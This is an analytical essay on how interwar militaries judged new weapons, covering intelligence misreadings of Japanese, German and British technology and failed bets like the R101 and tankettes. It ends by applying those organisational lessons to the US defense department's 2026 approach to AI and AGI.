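Thomas Mahnken's *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002) examines how well American army and navy intelligence understood new developments in the Japanese, German and British militaries. Forest's review, *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (2003), says the book's nine cases show mixed results. American officers learned some of Germany's best-kept secrets, and what they learned about German and British armor helped shape American tank forces. Reports on Japanese landings in China influenced the design of American landing craft. But American intelligence failed to understand German air doctrine and capabilities, German ballistic and cruise missiles, and much of Japan's new weaponry. Belt (2020), in *Dorwart's History of the Office of Naval Intelligence, 1865–1945*, describes most writing on the US Navy's intelligence office as critical, so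 this assessment is more favorable than usual.

Mahnken finds that intelligence services watch established weapons more than they look for new ones. He also finds that they notice small changes to weapons proven in war more readily than ideas untested in combat, and that they recognize an innovation more easily when their own armed forces are exploring the same thing.

He also divides innovation into speculation, experimentation and implementation, each of which leaves signs that outsiders can look for. Mahnken (2011), in *China's Anti-Access Strategy in Historical and Theoretical Perspective*, applies these stages to Chinese missiles:

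1. During speculation, officers form groups to study a new way of fighting and collect information on foreign work.
2. During experimentation, the service tests the idea.
3. During implementation, it creates units, rewrites doctrine, opens career paths, changes what its schools teach and practices in the field.

### The Long Lance

In 1935 the Japanese navy began using the Type 93 torpedo, later nicknamed the Long Lance in the West. It burned its fuel with oxygen instead of compressed air, which gave it a very long range and left almost no visible wake.

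The American naval attaché and his assistant visited Japan's main torpedo school in March 1937 and asked the right questions. Their hosts said their only work on wakeless torpedoes had been on an electric one, which they had abandoned. They also said a torpedo wider than 21 inches would be too cumbersome for a destroyer, and quickly took the Americans to see a 21-inch one. In fact, Japanese destroyers had carried 24-inch torpedoes since the 1920s. The Americans believed the lies, which fit what they already thought.

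By April 1940 the attaché in Tokyo had heard so many rumors of 24-inch torpedoes that he suggested Washington take them seriously, although he could not verify any. The Office of Naval Intelligence did not accept the 24-inch size until April 1943. The table, based on Pyke, shows how far off American assumptions were.

| | American assumption | Japanese equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedo diameter | 21 inches | 24 inches on most cruisers and destroyers |
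| Range | Too short to threaten ships in a gun battle | Up to 40 km |
| Tubes on a Takao-class cruiser | 8 | 16 |
| Spare torpedoes | None on most ships | Common, and crews could reload in 3–5 minutes |

The rumors deserved more weight if they were independent. Suppose an analyst gave the 24-inch torpedo a 10 percent chance of existing, and each report was twice as likely if the torpedo existed as if it didn't. Four independent reports would raise the chance to 64 percent. If all four repeated the same dockyard rumor, they would count as one report and raise it to only 18 percent. But even an 18 percent chance would have justified a simple precaution, such as telling cruiser captains to change course often during a night battle.

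American officers believed the reports about Japanese night training. In 1934 the attaché described long and realistic night exercises, and by 1937 somebody in Washington was heavily underlining such passages. Yet no American exercise between the wars trained cruisers and destroyers to fight a similar enemy force at night. In several battles around Guadalcanal, American ships held a steady course while firing, well within torpedo range. The Allies lost four heavy cruisers and more than 1,000 men off Savo Island in August 1942. The US Navy had better technology, but according to *Asymmetric Warfare at Sea* (Mahnken, 2011), it lost all but one of the campaign's major engagements.

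Even combat did not quickly show the Americans what Japanese torpedoes could do. The American plan for Tassafaronga, on 30 November 1942, drew on many lessons from earlier battles, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Battle of Tassafaronga*, but Japanese torpedoes still hit four American cruisers and sank one. Rear Admiral Wright reasoned correctly that torpedoes like his own could hardly have done this. But according to Rebellion Research's *Battle of Tassafaronga*, he attributed the hits to lucky shots from submarines, though no Japanese submarines took part in the battle.

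### The Zero

American reports on Japanese aircraft usually assumed that Japan copied foreign designs, which was a fair description of the 1920s but wrong by the mid-1930s. One report did reflect the change, after the Chinese shot down an A5M, the Zero's predecessor, in February 1938 and found that the Japanese had built the airframe, engine and instruments themselves. Other reports continued to attribute Japanese aircraft to foreign designs. Observers took Japan's G3M bomber for a copy of a Junkers or a Heinkel, and in November 1940 a supposedly reliable source described the single-engined Zero as a twin-engined aircraft derived from a Dutch design.

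In January 1941 the Japanese let the American assistant naval attaché for air sit in a Zero at an exhibition near Tokyo. He reported its weight, engine power and construction, but some readers accused him of understating its weight and overstating its speed. American engineers could not see why anyone would build such a light fighter. Japanese industry struggled to make powerful engines, so the designer left out armor and self-sealing fuel tanks to get speed, range and agility from a small engine. American analysts knew about the industrial weakness but apparently did not ask how a good designer would get around it.

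Americans also misread a true statement about the Zero. A captured Japanese bomber pilot said the fighter was meant to dive on its enemy and climb away, not to do much aerobatics. This was fair in comparison with the A5M, which was even more agile. But in July 1941 an American major, relying partly on Chinese reports, concluded that the Zero turned in a wide circle. In fact, tight turns at low speed were one of its main strengths.

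Pyke blames these errors mainly on Japanese secrecy rather than racism. His supervisor, John Ferris, had led historians away from the older emphasis on racism. Pyke thinks the errors did limited damage, because American analysts correctly judged that Japan could not win a long war, and pilots learned what the Zero could do in their first fights with it. He is convincing about Japanese industry, but secrecy explains only why Americans lacked facts, and in several cases they had the facts and rejected them. In April 1940 the attaché correctly reported that the Mogami-class cruisers had replaced their 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance replied that the ships could not carry the weight. The Bureau had some reason for doubt, since the first ship's welds had failed during her trials in 1935, but Japan had rebuilt the class since then. Once a good report had reached Washington,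 a low opinion of Japanese engineering, whether racist or just out of date, probably did as much harm as secrecy.

### The German air force

While Japan hid its best weapons, Germany often showed off its air force and exaggerated its strength. In March 1935 Hitler told two British ministers that Germany had caught up with Britain in the air. The Air Ministry doubted this, but the Cabinet sped up Britain's air expansion program.

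Truman Smith, the American military attaché in Berlin, invited the aviator Charles Lindbergh to Germany, and the Germans showed him factories and aircraft that they might not have shown an ordinary attaché. In September 1938 Lindbergh told the American ambassador in London that Germany was stronger in the air than all the other European countries combined. General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, had toured Germany that August and came home expecting his own force to last about two weeks in a war. People believed both men because they were distinguished airmen who had seen the aircraft themselves. But the Germans had chosen what to show them, and a visitor to an airfield can't easily tell how many aircraft lack spare parts or trained crews.

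Britain estimated the number of German aircraft fairly accurately. The Air Ministry had expected Germany to have 1,350 long-range bombers in the summer of 1938, and Germany had somewhat over 1,100, about half of them ready to fly. British planners were much less accurate about what the bombers could do. In 1937 they estimated that a 60-day attack would kill 600,000 people, but the eight months of heavy bombing in 1940–41 killed about 43,000. Such an estimate multiplies the number of bombers by the tons each drops and the deaths per ton, so if each of these figures is double the true one, the result is eight times the true number of deaths.

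The planners also assumed that Germany intended to open a war by bombing London, much as the RAF wanted to bomb Germany. In September 1938 the German general Hellmuth Felmy, who had studied the question for Göring, reported that a decisive air war against Britain was impossible with the forces available. Fear of the bombers made British ministers more willing to give way to Hitler at Munich that month, though historians disagree about how much. The exaggeration also did some good, because the same fear made it easier to fund radar and fighters.

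### The airship flights and the Oslo Report

In 1939 Wolfgang Martini, the German air force's head of signals, suspected that the tall masts on the English coast had something to do with radar. He put radio receivers on the airship Graf Zeppelin and sent it along the coast. British operators followed the airship on their screens, but its crew identified no radar signals. Accounts differ about the reason. In some, the receivers were searching the shorter wavelengths that German radar used. In others, the crew heard pulses from Chain Home, the British radar network, but took them for electrical interference or research on the upper atmosphere. In either case, their knowledge of German radar made British radar harder to recognize.

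A year later German intelligence knew that British controllers on the ground were directing fighters by radio. It wrongly inferred from this that squadrons were tied to their home districts, so that a massed attack would meet only weak local resistance.

British intelligence got its best early evidence of German radar from an anonymous report mailed to the British legation in Oslo in November 1939. Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German physicist at Siemens, wrote the document, now called the Oslo Report. He described rockets, new torpedoes and two kinds of radar, and wrote that German radar had detected British bombers about 120 kilometers away during a raid in September.

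R. V. Jones, a young physicist in the Air Ministry's intelligence branch, took the report seriously, partly because Mayer had enclosed an electronic tube that British experts could examine. Others suspected a German trick because they doubted that one man could know so much and because some details were wrong, such as a much too high production rate for a new bomber. Their suspicion was reasonable, since a deceiver would also have mixed truth with lies. But they could have done as Jones did and kept the report, checking its claims as new evidence came in.

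Some of that evidence was already available. Early in 1940 a British radar expert examined the wreck of the Graf Spee off Montevideo and recognized its radar aerial, but his findings took about a year to reach Jones. Some British officials still doubted that Germany had radar until early 1941, when a reconnaissance aircraft photographed two Freya sets on the French coast.

### Whether services see best what they are trying themselves

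Tanks and landing craft support Mahnken's third pattern, because the American services were working on both and learned from foreign examples. However, this evidence may be less independent than it looks. If success is judged by whether a report influenced American equipment or doctrine, only a service already interested in the subject could easily succeed.

The other cases fit less well. The US Navy had used torpedoes for decades but still misjudged the Japanese ones. Germany had excellent radar but did not recognize Britain's. Pyke finds that American observers knew almost nothing about how Japan combined air power with its fleet, although the US Navy was a leader in carrier aviation. Japan only joined its carriers into one force in April 1941, so the observers had little time to notice that change. Experience with a technology seems to help people decide where to look, but it can also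 mislead them about what they find, particularly when a rival has solved the same problem differently.

Mirror imaging, historians' term for the habit of assuming that a rival thinks and fights like one's own side, isn't always a mistake. American and Japanese fighter pilots used very similar tactics, and Pyke points out that the Americans would have done better to assume this than to rate Japanese pilots as inferior.

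### Missing an advance and inventing one

The same American navy that underestimated Japan's torpedoes also believed in Japanese warships that did not exist. Several supposedly reliable reports described very large cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns. Pyke writes that the United States ordered six large cruisers to counter them, and that Japan then planned its own in reply to the American ones. (The reports he cites date from 1941, but the US Navy had ordered its ships in September 1940, so earlier rumors must have been responsible.)

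Missing a real advance and imagining a false one seem to share a cause, since people without good evidence fall back on what they expect. American officers expected Japan to build copied aircraft and ordinary torpedoes, but they also expected it to cheat on warship sizes, as it often had. Contempt for Japan can't explain the cruisers they imagined. Deception can cause either error, depending on whether the rival wants to look weak or strong.

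Institutional interest may also have contributed to these errors. Belief in cruisers that did not exist gave the US Navy a reason to build more ships, whereas a superior Japanese torpedo would have embarrassed the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for American torpedoes. This is a guess about motives, and an honest officer could have made both mistakes.

Mahnken's stages would have helped analysts ask better questions about Japan. Its navy was clearly implementing something, because it created a dedicated Night Battle Force in 1936 and built its destroyers around torpedoes. Analysts who asked why the navy expected those ships to survive a close approach to American battleships might have discovered the long-range torpedo. The Germans could likewise have studied British air defense exercises, instead of listening only for signals they recognized.

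*Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999) suggests checking first whether a country has reasons to innovate, such as serious threats, scarce resources or ambitions to overturn the existing order, and then whether it has social cohesion, senior officers who promote new methods, and careers open to reformers. Analysts then have to study the country's strategy to judge what it might do. Japan had clear reasons to innovate because the treaties had left it with fewer battleships than the United States and it needed some other way to win. Italy also had great ambitions and scarce resources but produced much less. The indicators come from three successful cases, two of them after 1945, so nobody knows how often the same signs appear in forces that fail to innovate.

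## Interwar bets that failed, and what they do to the comparison

Tanks, carriers and radar all mattered in the Second World War, so anyone who doubted them between the wars now looks at least partly wrong. But armed forces also spent money on giant airships, two-man tankettes and fighters that could not fire forward, and officers who doubted those now look sensible. Drawing a general conclusion about doubters from tanks, carriers and radar alone would be selection bias if those cases were chosen because of how they turned out.

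The table sorts a few cases by what a service did and how the technology turned out. Unlike the four verdicts used for the battleship, it leaves out what the evidence favored at the time.

| | The technology worked | The technology failed |
|---|---|---|
| The service backed it | Carriers in the US Navy | Tankettes in the Italian army |
| The service resisted it | Air-warning radar on German warships | The "death ray" in Britain |

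Most histories of innovation draw their cases from the left column. The bottom-right cell is especially easy to overlook, because a service that turns down a useless device leaves little record beyond a few memos. Historians remember the death ray mainly because the calculation that ruled it out led to radar.

### How leaving out the failures flatters the enthusiasts

Suppose inventors offer a military service 100 new weapons, of which 30 would work. Enthusiasts persuade it to buy 60, and skeptics persuade it to reject the other 40.

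| | Worked | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Turned down | 6 | 34 | 40 |

The enthusiasts were right about 24 of their 60 weapons (40 percent), and the skeptics were right about 34 of their 40 (85 percent). A historian who studies only the 30 weapons that worked will find that the enthusiasts were right all 24 times and the skeptics were wrong all six times. Adding six of the failed purchases for balance still gives the enthusiasts a success rate of 80 percent (24 of 30), twice the true figure.

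The historian can correctly conclude from the 30 successes that the service bought 80 percent of the useful weapons. But it could have bought all of them by buying everything, and the historian's sample would not show what the 70 failures cost.

A success rate of 40 percent may still be good enough. War on the Rocks' *Five Costs of Military Innovation* points out that many ideas and prototypes fail for every one that succeeds. Whether that failure rate is tolerable depends on how serious the consequences of failure are.

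### R101

In 1924 the rigid airship, a light metal frame holding bags of lighter-than-air gas, looked like a better way to travel long distances than the airplane. Airplanes of the 1920s had a range of 300 to 500 miles, flew only by day and had unreliable engines (Davison, 2015, *The R.101 story*). By 1927 more than a hundred people had crossed the Atlantic by airship, while Charles Lindbergh was only the third to cross it nonstop by airplane.

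The British Air Ministry's airship project was mainly civil, intended to carry passengers and mail around the empire. The ministry ordered two ships to the same specification. A Vickers subsidiary built the fairly conventional R100, while the state-run Royal Airship Works tried out new ideas in the R101.

The R101's gas could lift about 150 tons. The plan allowed 90 tons for the ship and 60 for a useful load of fuel, people and cargo. In a May 1931 debate, which Hansard titles *Statement by the Prime Minister*, the former air minister Samuel Hoare put the useful load at about 35 tons. By that figure, the ship was about 28 percent heavier than planned, which reduced its useful load by 42 percent. Hoare blamed changes made for safety. The engineer Southwell, in a letter that Davison prints, pointed to a more basic difficulty. Designers had to settle the size of the gasbags before starting detailed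 work, so they had to guess the weight of a structure that nobody had built.

Hot air is thinner and gives less lift, which made a flight to India especially hard. After ten test flights, the builders lengthened the airship to 777 feet to fit another gasbag, according to UK Parliament's *The Flight to India*. They flew it once more before it left for India on 4 October 1930, carrying the air minister, Lord Thomson. It crashed in northern France that night. The fire killed 48 of the 54 people aboard, including Thomson and most of Britain's leading airship experts.

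Thomson had promised a year earlier that nobody would press the staff to make a long flight before the R101 was ready. John Moore-Brabazon, an assessor at the official inquiry, privately blamed political pressure, shortened trials and the lack of anyone at the Air Ministry who could veto an unready project. He named two distinguished officers who had been unable to take a strong line, John Higgins and Hugh Dowding. Dowding had taken charge of the RAF's supply and research only five weeks before the flight. The R101 may have taught him to insist on a demonstration before he funded radar in 1935, but that was an obvious thing to ask for.

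The published report was gentler than Moore-Brabazon's private list, and he congratulated its chairman on having "offended nobody". Relatives and colleagues also wanted to protect the reputations of the dead. This makes failures harder to study even when historians look for them.

The R101's crash did not prove that airships were a bad idea. Wing Commander Cave-Browne-Cave, who had been responsible for its engines, thought the airship could almost certainly have reached India without the minister's party and the fixed date. The R100 had already flown to Montreal and back. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, told Parliament that airships had "neither proved a failure nor achieved an assured success".

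The whole program had cost £2.35 million, less than a third of the price of one new battleship in 1936. The R101 had cost about £603,500 of this by March 1930, against an estimate of £527,000 (Hansard (1930)), and the contract price of the R100 was £350,000 (Hansard (1929)). The program was a cheap hedge, at least in money. MacDonald wanted to keep the R100 for research, at no more than £140,000 a year, but the Depression was squeezing the budget, and by November 1931 the government had sold her for scrap at a fraction of her cost (Hansard (1931)). Airplanes proved to be the better idea and took over the routes planned for airships. The airship was still a reasonable idea in 1924, though the decision to fly the R101 to India that night was bad by any standard.

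### Moffett's other program

William Moffett, the admiral who built up American carrier aviation, was also the main champion of the Navy's airships. He wanted them to scout for the fleet across the Pacific because they could search much faster than cruisers and stay up much longer than airplanes. The airships Akron and Macon used helium, which doesn't burn, and carried small airplanes that could take off from a trapeze under the hull and hook back on. MacDonald put the capital cost of the American program at £2.5 million, slightly more than Britain had spent.

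In April 1933 the Akron hit the sea in a storm off New Jersey. She carried hardly any life jackets, and 73 of the 76 people aboard died, including Moffett. In February 1935 a gust off California tore away the Macon's upper fin, which the Navy had not finished strengthening. The airship was lost, but only two of her crew died. The Shenandoah had broken up in a storm in 1925, so the Navy had lost three of the four rigid airships it had commissioned. A month after the Macon's loss, the prototype of the Catalina flying boat first flew. Catalinas could do much of the same scouting at a small fraction of the price.

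Moffett used the same methods for both programs. His budget, long tenure and contacts in Congress kept a program alive long enough to show what it could do, whether or not the idea behind it was good.

He might have noticed two differences between carriers and airships. The crew of the experimental carrier Langley could try a new way of landing many times, and a mistake usually meant losing one airplane and perhaps its pilot. A mistake with an airship could destroy the ship and kill the people who had learned to fly it. Improvements in airplanes also made carriers more useful, but they made airplanes a stronger competitor to airships. The first difference was visible in the 1920s, but the second was harder to judge because nobody knew how quickly the range of airplanes would grow.

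The skeptics' arguments don't distinguish airships from carriers well either. An officer who thought airships were too fragile and expensive to risk in battle could have said much the same about carriers, and he would have been right only about airships. Forecasters outside the services had mixed records too. Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer note in *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* that in 1925 Liddell Hart correctly foresaw the importance of aircraft, tanks and submarines but overestimated poison gas.

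### Tankettes

The Carden-Loyd tankette, designed in Britain in the late 1920s, carried two men and a machine gun, weighed about a ton and a half and had armor less than 10 millimeters thick. It was cheap and easy to hide. But it had no turret, so the gunner could fire only roughly forward, and even an anti-tank rifle could pierce it.

Foreign armies built far more tankettes than Britain did. Poland made almost 600, Italy more than 2,000 and the Soviet Union more than 2,500. The Soviets hedged in 1930, when a team led by Khalepsky bought both the Carden-Loyd tankette and a heavier Vickers tank, which became the basis of the T-26. The Red Army soon moved its tankettes to training and towing, where they were useful because it needed thousands of drivers quickly.

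Italy was slower to replace its tankettes. In December 1935 Ethiopian soldiers on foot overran a column of them, and in 1937 Soviet T-26s outgunned them in Spain, but they still made up most of Italy's armor when it entered the war in June 1940. Buying them in 1933 was defensible, because Italy had weak industry and a mountainous border where small vehicles made some sense, but relying on them after Spain was harmful conservatism about a fairly new weapon. In Poland in 1939, a few tankettes with 20-millimeter guns knocked out German tanks, but most Polish tankettes had only machine guns.

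The tankette also doesn't fit neatly into either column of the first table. It was a bad tank, but the British turned the design into a useful open-topped carrier for infantry and their weapons, and the Allies built tens of thousands of these carriers.

### Extra turrets and unescorted bombers

Multi-turret tanks were probably the worst idea of the group. In 1926 Vickers built the Independent, which had one turret for its main gun and four for machine guns. The Soviet Union produced about 60 T-35s, which also had five turrets, and some 500 smaller tanks with three. One commander could not properly direct so many gunners, and the turrets added weight that designers could have used for armor. Most of the T-35s broke down or ran out of fuel in the first weeks of the German invasion. The British army deserves limited credit for buying only one Independent, because it could hardly have afforded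 more.

The Boulton Paul Defiant was a more reasonable mistake. This British fighter had four guns in a turret behind the pilot and none facing forward, so that it could fly alongside bombers and shoot at them. When the RAF asked for such an aircraft in 1935, it expected German bombers to come without fighters, which could not reach England from Germany. The fall of France put England within their range. On 19 July 1940 German fighters shot down most of a formation of nine Defiants, and the RAF soon stopped using them by day. It had bought about a thousand and could still use many of them at night.

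The belief that bombers could defend themselves by day also had some basis at first. In 1935 the prototype of the American B-17 was about as fast as the fighters of the time. But fighters improved, as the British found over the Heligoland Bight in 1939. The Americans thought better-armed bombers in tighter formations could succeed, but on 14 October 1943 they lost 60 of 291 bombers on a raid against Schweinfurt. At that rate, a crew would have had less than a 0.5 percent chance of surviving a tour of 25 missions. Even if only 5 percent of bombers were lost per mission, the chance would have been about 28 percent. Escort fighters with enough range largely solved the problem in 1944. It was reasonable to try the idea in 1935 but not to continue with it into the autumn of 1943.

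### Rosen's missing failures

In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen left out mistaken innovations because, he wrote, he had searched hard and found "no clear-cut cases of bad innovation" in the American armed forces. The American errors he found looked to him like failures to innovate. He may have found no bad innovations partly because the field tends to count only improvements as innovations, as Grissom pointed out. Kuo knows of only two published political science studies that offer a theory of how innovation can do harm.

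Rosen's distinction is also hard to apply. A service that commits itself to one idea neglects another, so almost any bad innovation can also be described as a failure to innovate in whatever the service neglected. For example, he could describe the losses over Schweinfurt as a failure to develop escort fighters. This is partly true, but the air force neglected escorts largely because it believed its bombers did not need them.

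The American airships are a weaker counterexample than they look. Two ships did not change how the Navy fought, so Rosen could fairly say they never amounted to an innovation. But many bad ideas end at that stage, so a study that counts only large, completed changes will exclude most failures from the start.

Kuo's example of British tank brigades doesn't contradict Rosen, who was writing about the United States, but *Military Magic* also has American cases. The clearest is the Army's pentomic division of the mid-1950s, which replaced regiments with five smaller battle groups that could spread out on a nuclear battlefield. The Army abandoned it within about five years. It seems a fairly clear case of bad innovation, although no pentomic division fought in a war, so nobody knows how badly it would have done.

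### Whether anything predicted success

Neither a determined champion nor political pressure showed which bets would succeed. Moffett championed one success and one failure. Political pressure rushed the R101 into its fatal flight, but it also helped Britain get more fighter squadrons in 1934.

Testing is a better candidate. Magula's June 2026 dissertation, *The Innovation Gamble*, compares eight peacetime innovations, including British and German armor and the pentomic division. He finds that innovations lasted when the service tested the concept before committing to it and when one organization controlled the doctrine, equipment and units that had to change together. If either condition was missing, services were more likely to adopt changes that they later rejected.

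The pattern is plausible, but a researcher who knows how a case ended may be quick to see thorough testing in the successes. Nor does lasting show that an innovation was right, since the Navy's Polaris missile, another of the eight, lasted for decades without being fired in war. A test also helps only if it includes the conditions that could defeat the idea, and trials against unescorted bombers would have made the Defiant look good.

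An officer in 1925 could not have used any of these features to predict that carriers would succeed and airships would fail. Testing in stages, with someone able to stop the project, did more to limit the damage from a wrong guess. If Bawdsey had failed, the RAF would have lost one radar station, whereas the R101 crash killed most of the people in Britain who could have built a better airship.

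## The same organizational features in defense institutions' handling of AGI

The RAF prepared for radar in stages that somebody could stop. It is hard to tell whether defense ministries are preparing for AGI in the same way, partly because they are doing so much work with ordinary AI, which people easily confuse with preparation for AGI.

A ministry can adopt AI quickly, giving soldiers and officials the tools that exist now, without forming a considered judgment about AGI, just as an admiral could plan a battle for 1937 without asking what aircraft would be able to do in 1945. Such a judgment is an estimate of what a much more capable system could do, how soon it might arrive, what it would change for the armed forces, and what evidence would alter the estimate. "Unlikely before 2045, so we will spend very little on it" would count as a judgment, and it might be right.

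The United States is a natural country to examine because its AI strategy is largely public and Congress has written AGI into law. Its record can't show whether Britain or China is doing better.

### Fast adoption and an unanswered question

The US Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). On 9 January 2026, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to make it an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The strategy starts seven projects, each under one leader who must show progress every month and arrange a demonstration by users within six months. One project develops AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to help plan and manage battles. Another, GenAI.mil, offers commercial AI models to three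 million military and civilian staff. The strategy aims to get new models to users within 30 days of their public release.

The unclassified strategy never mentions AGI, though it has a classified annex, so the department may have considered the subject in secret. The public text comes closest to a judgment when it claims that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend, but here it might only mean agreement among offices.

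If Hegseth meant it in the technical sense, whether the claim is true depends heavily on which system he had in mind. Suppose waiting would do 10 units of harm and remove the risk of misalignment, while deploying a misaligned system would do 100. Deploying now is better if the chance of misalignment is below 10 percent. If a misaligned system would do 10,000 units of harm, the chance has to be below 0.1 percent. The claim is plausible for a chatbot that drafts memos, but the strategy gives no reason to extend it to a system that could run a military campaign.

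Congress has asked the Defense Department for a judgment about advanced AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense act for fiscal 2026, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), instead required the secretary to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI. Senator Rounds's original bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The committee must also forecast the technology over several time horizons and meet at least every three months. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part.

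Public reporting does not make clear whether the committee has started work. Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal has complained that the Pentagon is good at assessing risks but has avoided assessing the risk of AI escaping control, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. He is a political opponent of the administration, but the January strategy gives his complaint some support.

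### Six features, restated for AGI

Six features recur in the interwar cases that went well. None guarantees a right answer, but outsiders can look for each without knowing when AGI will arrive.

| Feature | Interwar example | What would count for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A specified problem | Too few minutes to intercept bombers | A stated capability, and a quantity that somebody can measure |
| Tests that can fail | War games at Newport | Trials with a result, fixed in advance, that would change or stop a program |
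| An owner with a budget and a career path | Moffett's Bureau of Aeronautics | One office that answers for the AGI question, with its own money and promotion for its specialists |
| Technical staff beside users | Interception trials at Biggin Hill | Engineers who know the most advanced models working with the commanders who might depend on them |
| Old capabilities kept until the new one works | Battleships kept while carriers developed | Units that can still fight with the AI switched off |
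| Attention to foreign practice | American study of German armor | Regular estimates of rivals' progress, open to correction |

### A problem without a definition

Section 1535 does not define AGI, as Lawfare notes. Lawfare describes AGI as AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses IBM's definition, a system that can match or exceed people at any task. A system that could do most office work but not command a ship would be AGI under Lawfare's description but not under IBM's. Because of such differences in definition, one committee member could expect AGI in three years and another in twenty, even if they agreed on all the facts.

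The vocabulary became more confusing on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarizes that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so the new term would cover a program that forecasts demand for truck tires.

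In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office but left its existing programs unchanged, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Technologists usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses people in general (UA.News, *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the official term more aspirational than accurate.

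A report on "Super Intelligence" may now be about tire forecasts, so officials can no longer use the usual term to refer clearly to hypothetical superintelligence. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, which might partly fix this problem.

The department specifies narrower problems better. Open Arsenal, another of the seven projects, has to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and the time this takes can be measured. An equivalent for AGI might compare how quickly a rival's system could find and exploit a flaw in aerial refueling software with how quickly the department could repair it. Section 1535 calls for measurable goals to guide spending, but not for a figure of this kind. The lack of a specified problem points toward neglect, although the committee could supply much of what is missing in a page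 or two.

### Experiments, and who keeps score

The strategy includes a good deal of experimentation. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technologists to try new ways of fighting, and another builds simulations. The Department of War wants feedback from users within days and treats failed attempts as a way to learn faster. These practices are encouraging and resemble Reeves's work on the Langley.

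The scoring is less sound. Project leaders report every month on how quickly they deploy their systems, and the department will base later funding mainly on how much people use the systems and how much the systems help missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. This gives commanders a reason to include AI whether or not it helps, and discourages them from running the same exercise without AI, which they would need to do to find out whether it helps.

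Hegseth has said barriers in areas such as testing and evaluation now count as "operational risks", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The department's AI strategy creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Some of the rules are surely pointless, but people appointed to remove barriers have little reason to defend the useful ones.

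The board can't waive an act of Congress, including section 1533 of the same defense act, which requires a team to assess AI models. The deadline for forming the team is June 2026, and its assessment framework is due in June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The team must assess major systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. Under the 30-day rule, a model released in September 2026 should reach users in October, eight months before the framework for assessing it is due. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* discusses both the mandate for speed and the act's binding requirements, for program managers who have to satisfy both.

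Some tests of advanced models are secret. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House order of June 2026, acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. It provides for classified benchmarks, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Secrecy may be justified, because an enemy could learn from the results where to attack. But outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would delay anything, much as they couldn't check the results of the Navy's test explosions around the hull of the Washington.

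The companies that build the models have also promised tests. On 29 September the leaders of six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord is voluntary. It covers whether the companies' models behave as intended, so a ministry would still have to work out how AGI would affect its own plans.

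Section 1535 requires forecasts and analysis of AGI but no war games or trials. Without them, a committee will have trouble discovering that the forecast it favors is wrong.

### One owner for the tools, many for AGI

Responsibility for current AI is clear in the Department of War. Cameron Stanley runs the Super Intelligence Office and reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael also leads the department's other main innovation bodies, including the research agency DARPA, under a reorganization described in its *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem*.

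Stanley took over the office in January 2026 as its fourth permanent head since April 2022, whereas Moffett held his post for almost 12 years. Stanley's predecessor, Douglas Matty, was the third, according to MeriTalk's *Douglas Matty Wins Pentagon CDAO Job*. *Douglas Matty Leaving CDAO Post to Focus on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Matty left after about eight months to work on missile defense. The office also lost many senior and technical staff in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*.

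The department's spending on AI is hard to trace. MeriTalk reports that its budget request for fiscal 2026 was the first with a separate line for autonomy and AI. That line was $13.4 billion, but it also covers drones, uncrewed ships and similar systems, and only $200 million of it, or 1.5 percent, was specifically for AI and automation. The $200 million can't be all of the department's AI spending either, because in July 2026 one contractor won a task order worth $821 million for integration work on the department's data platform, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

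The strategy orders special hiring and pay and calls for every part of the department to plan how it will develop AI talent. It leaves open whether officers who specialize in AI can expect to reach high rank. Rosen thought this prospect of promotion was what made a change last.

Responsibility for AGI is shared among many officials who work on it part-time. Section 1535 names 13 senior posts for the steering committee, including the vice chiefs of the services. People that senior can act on their conclusions, but they all have other full-time jobs. The section gives the committee no budget of its own, and its authority ends on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the report is due.

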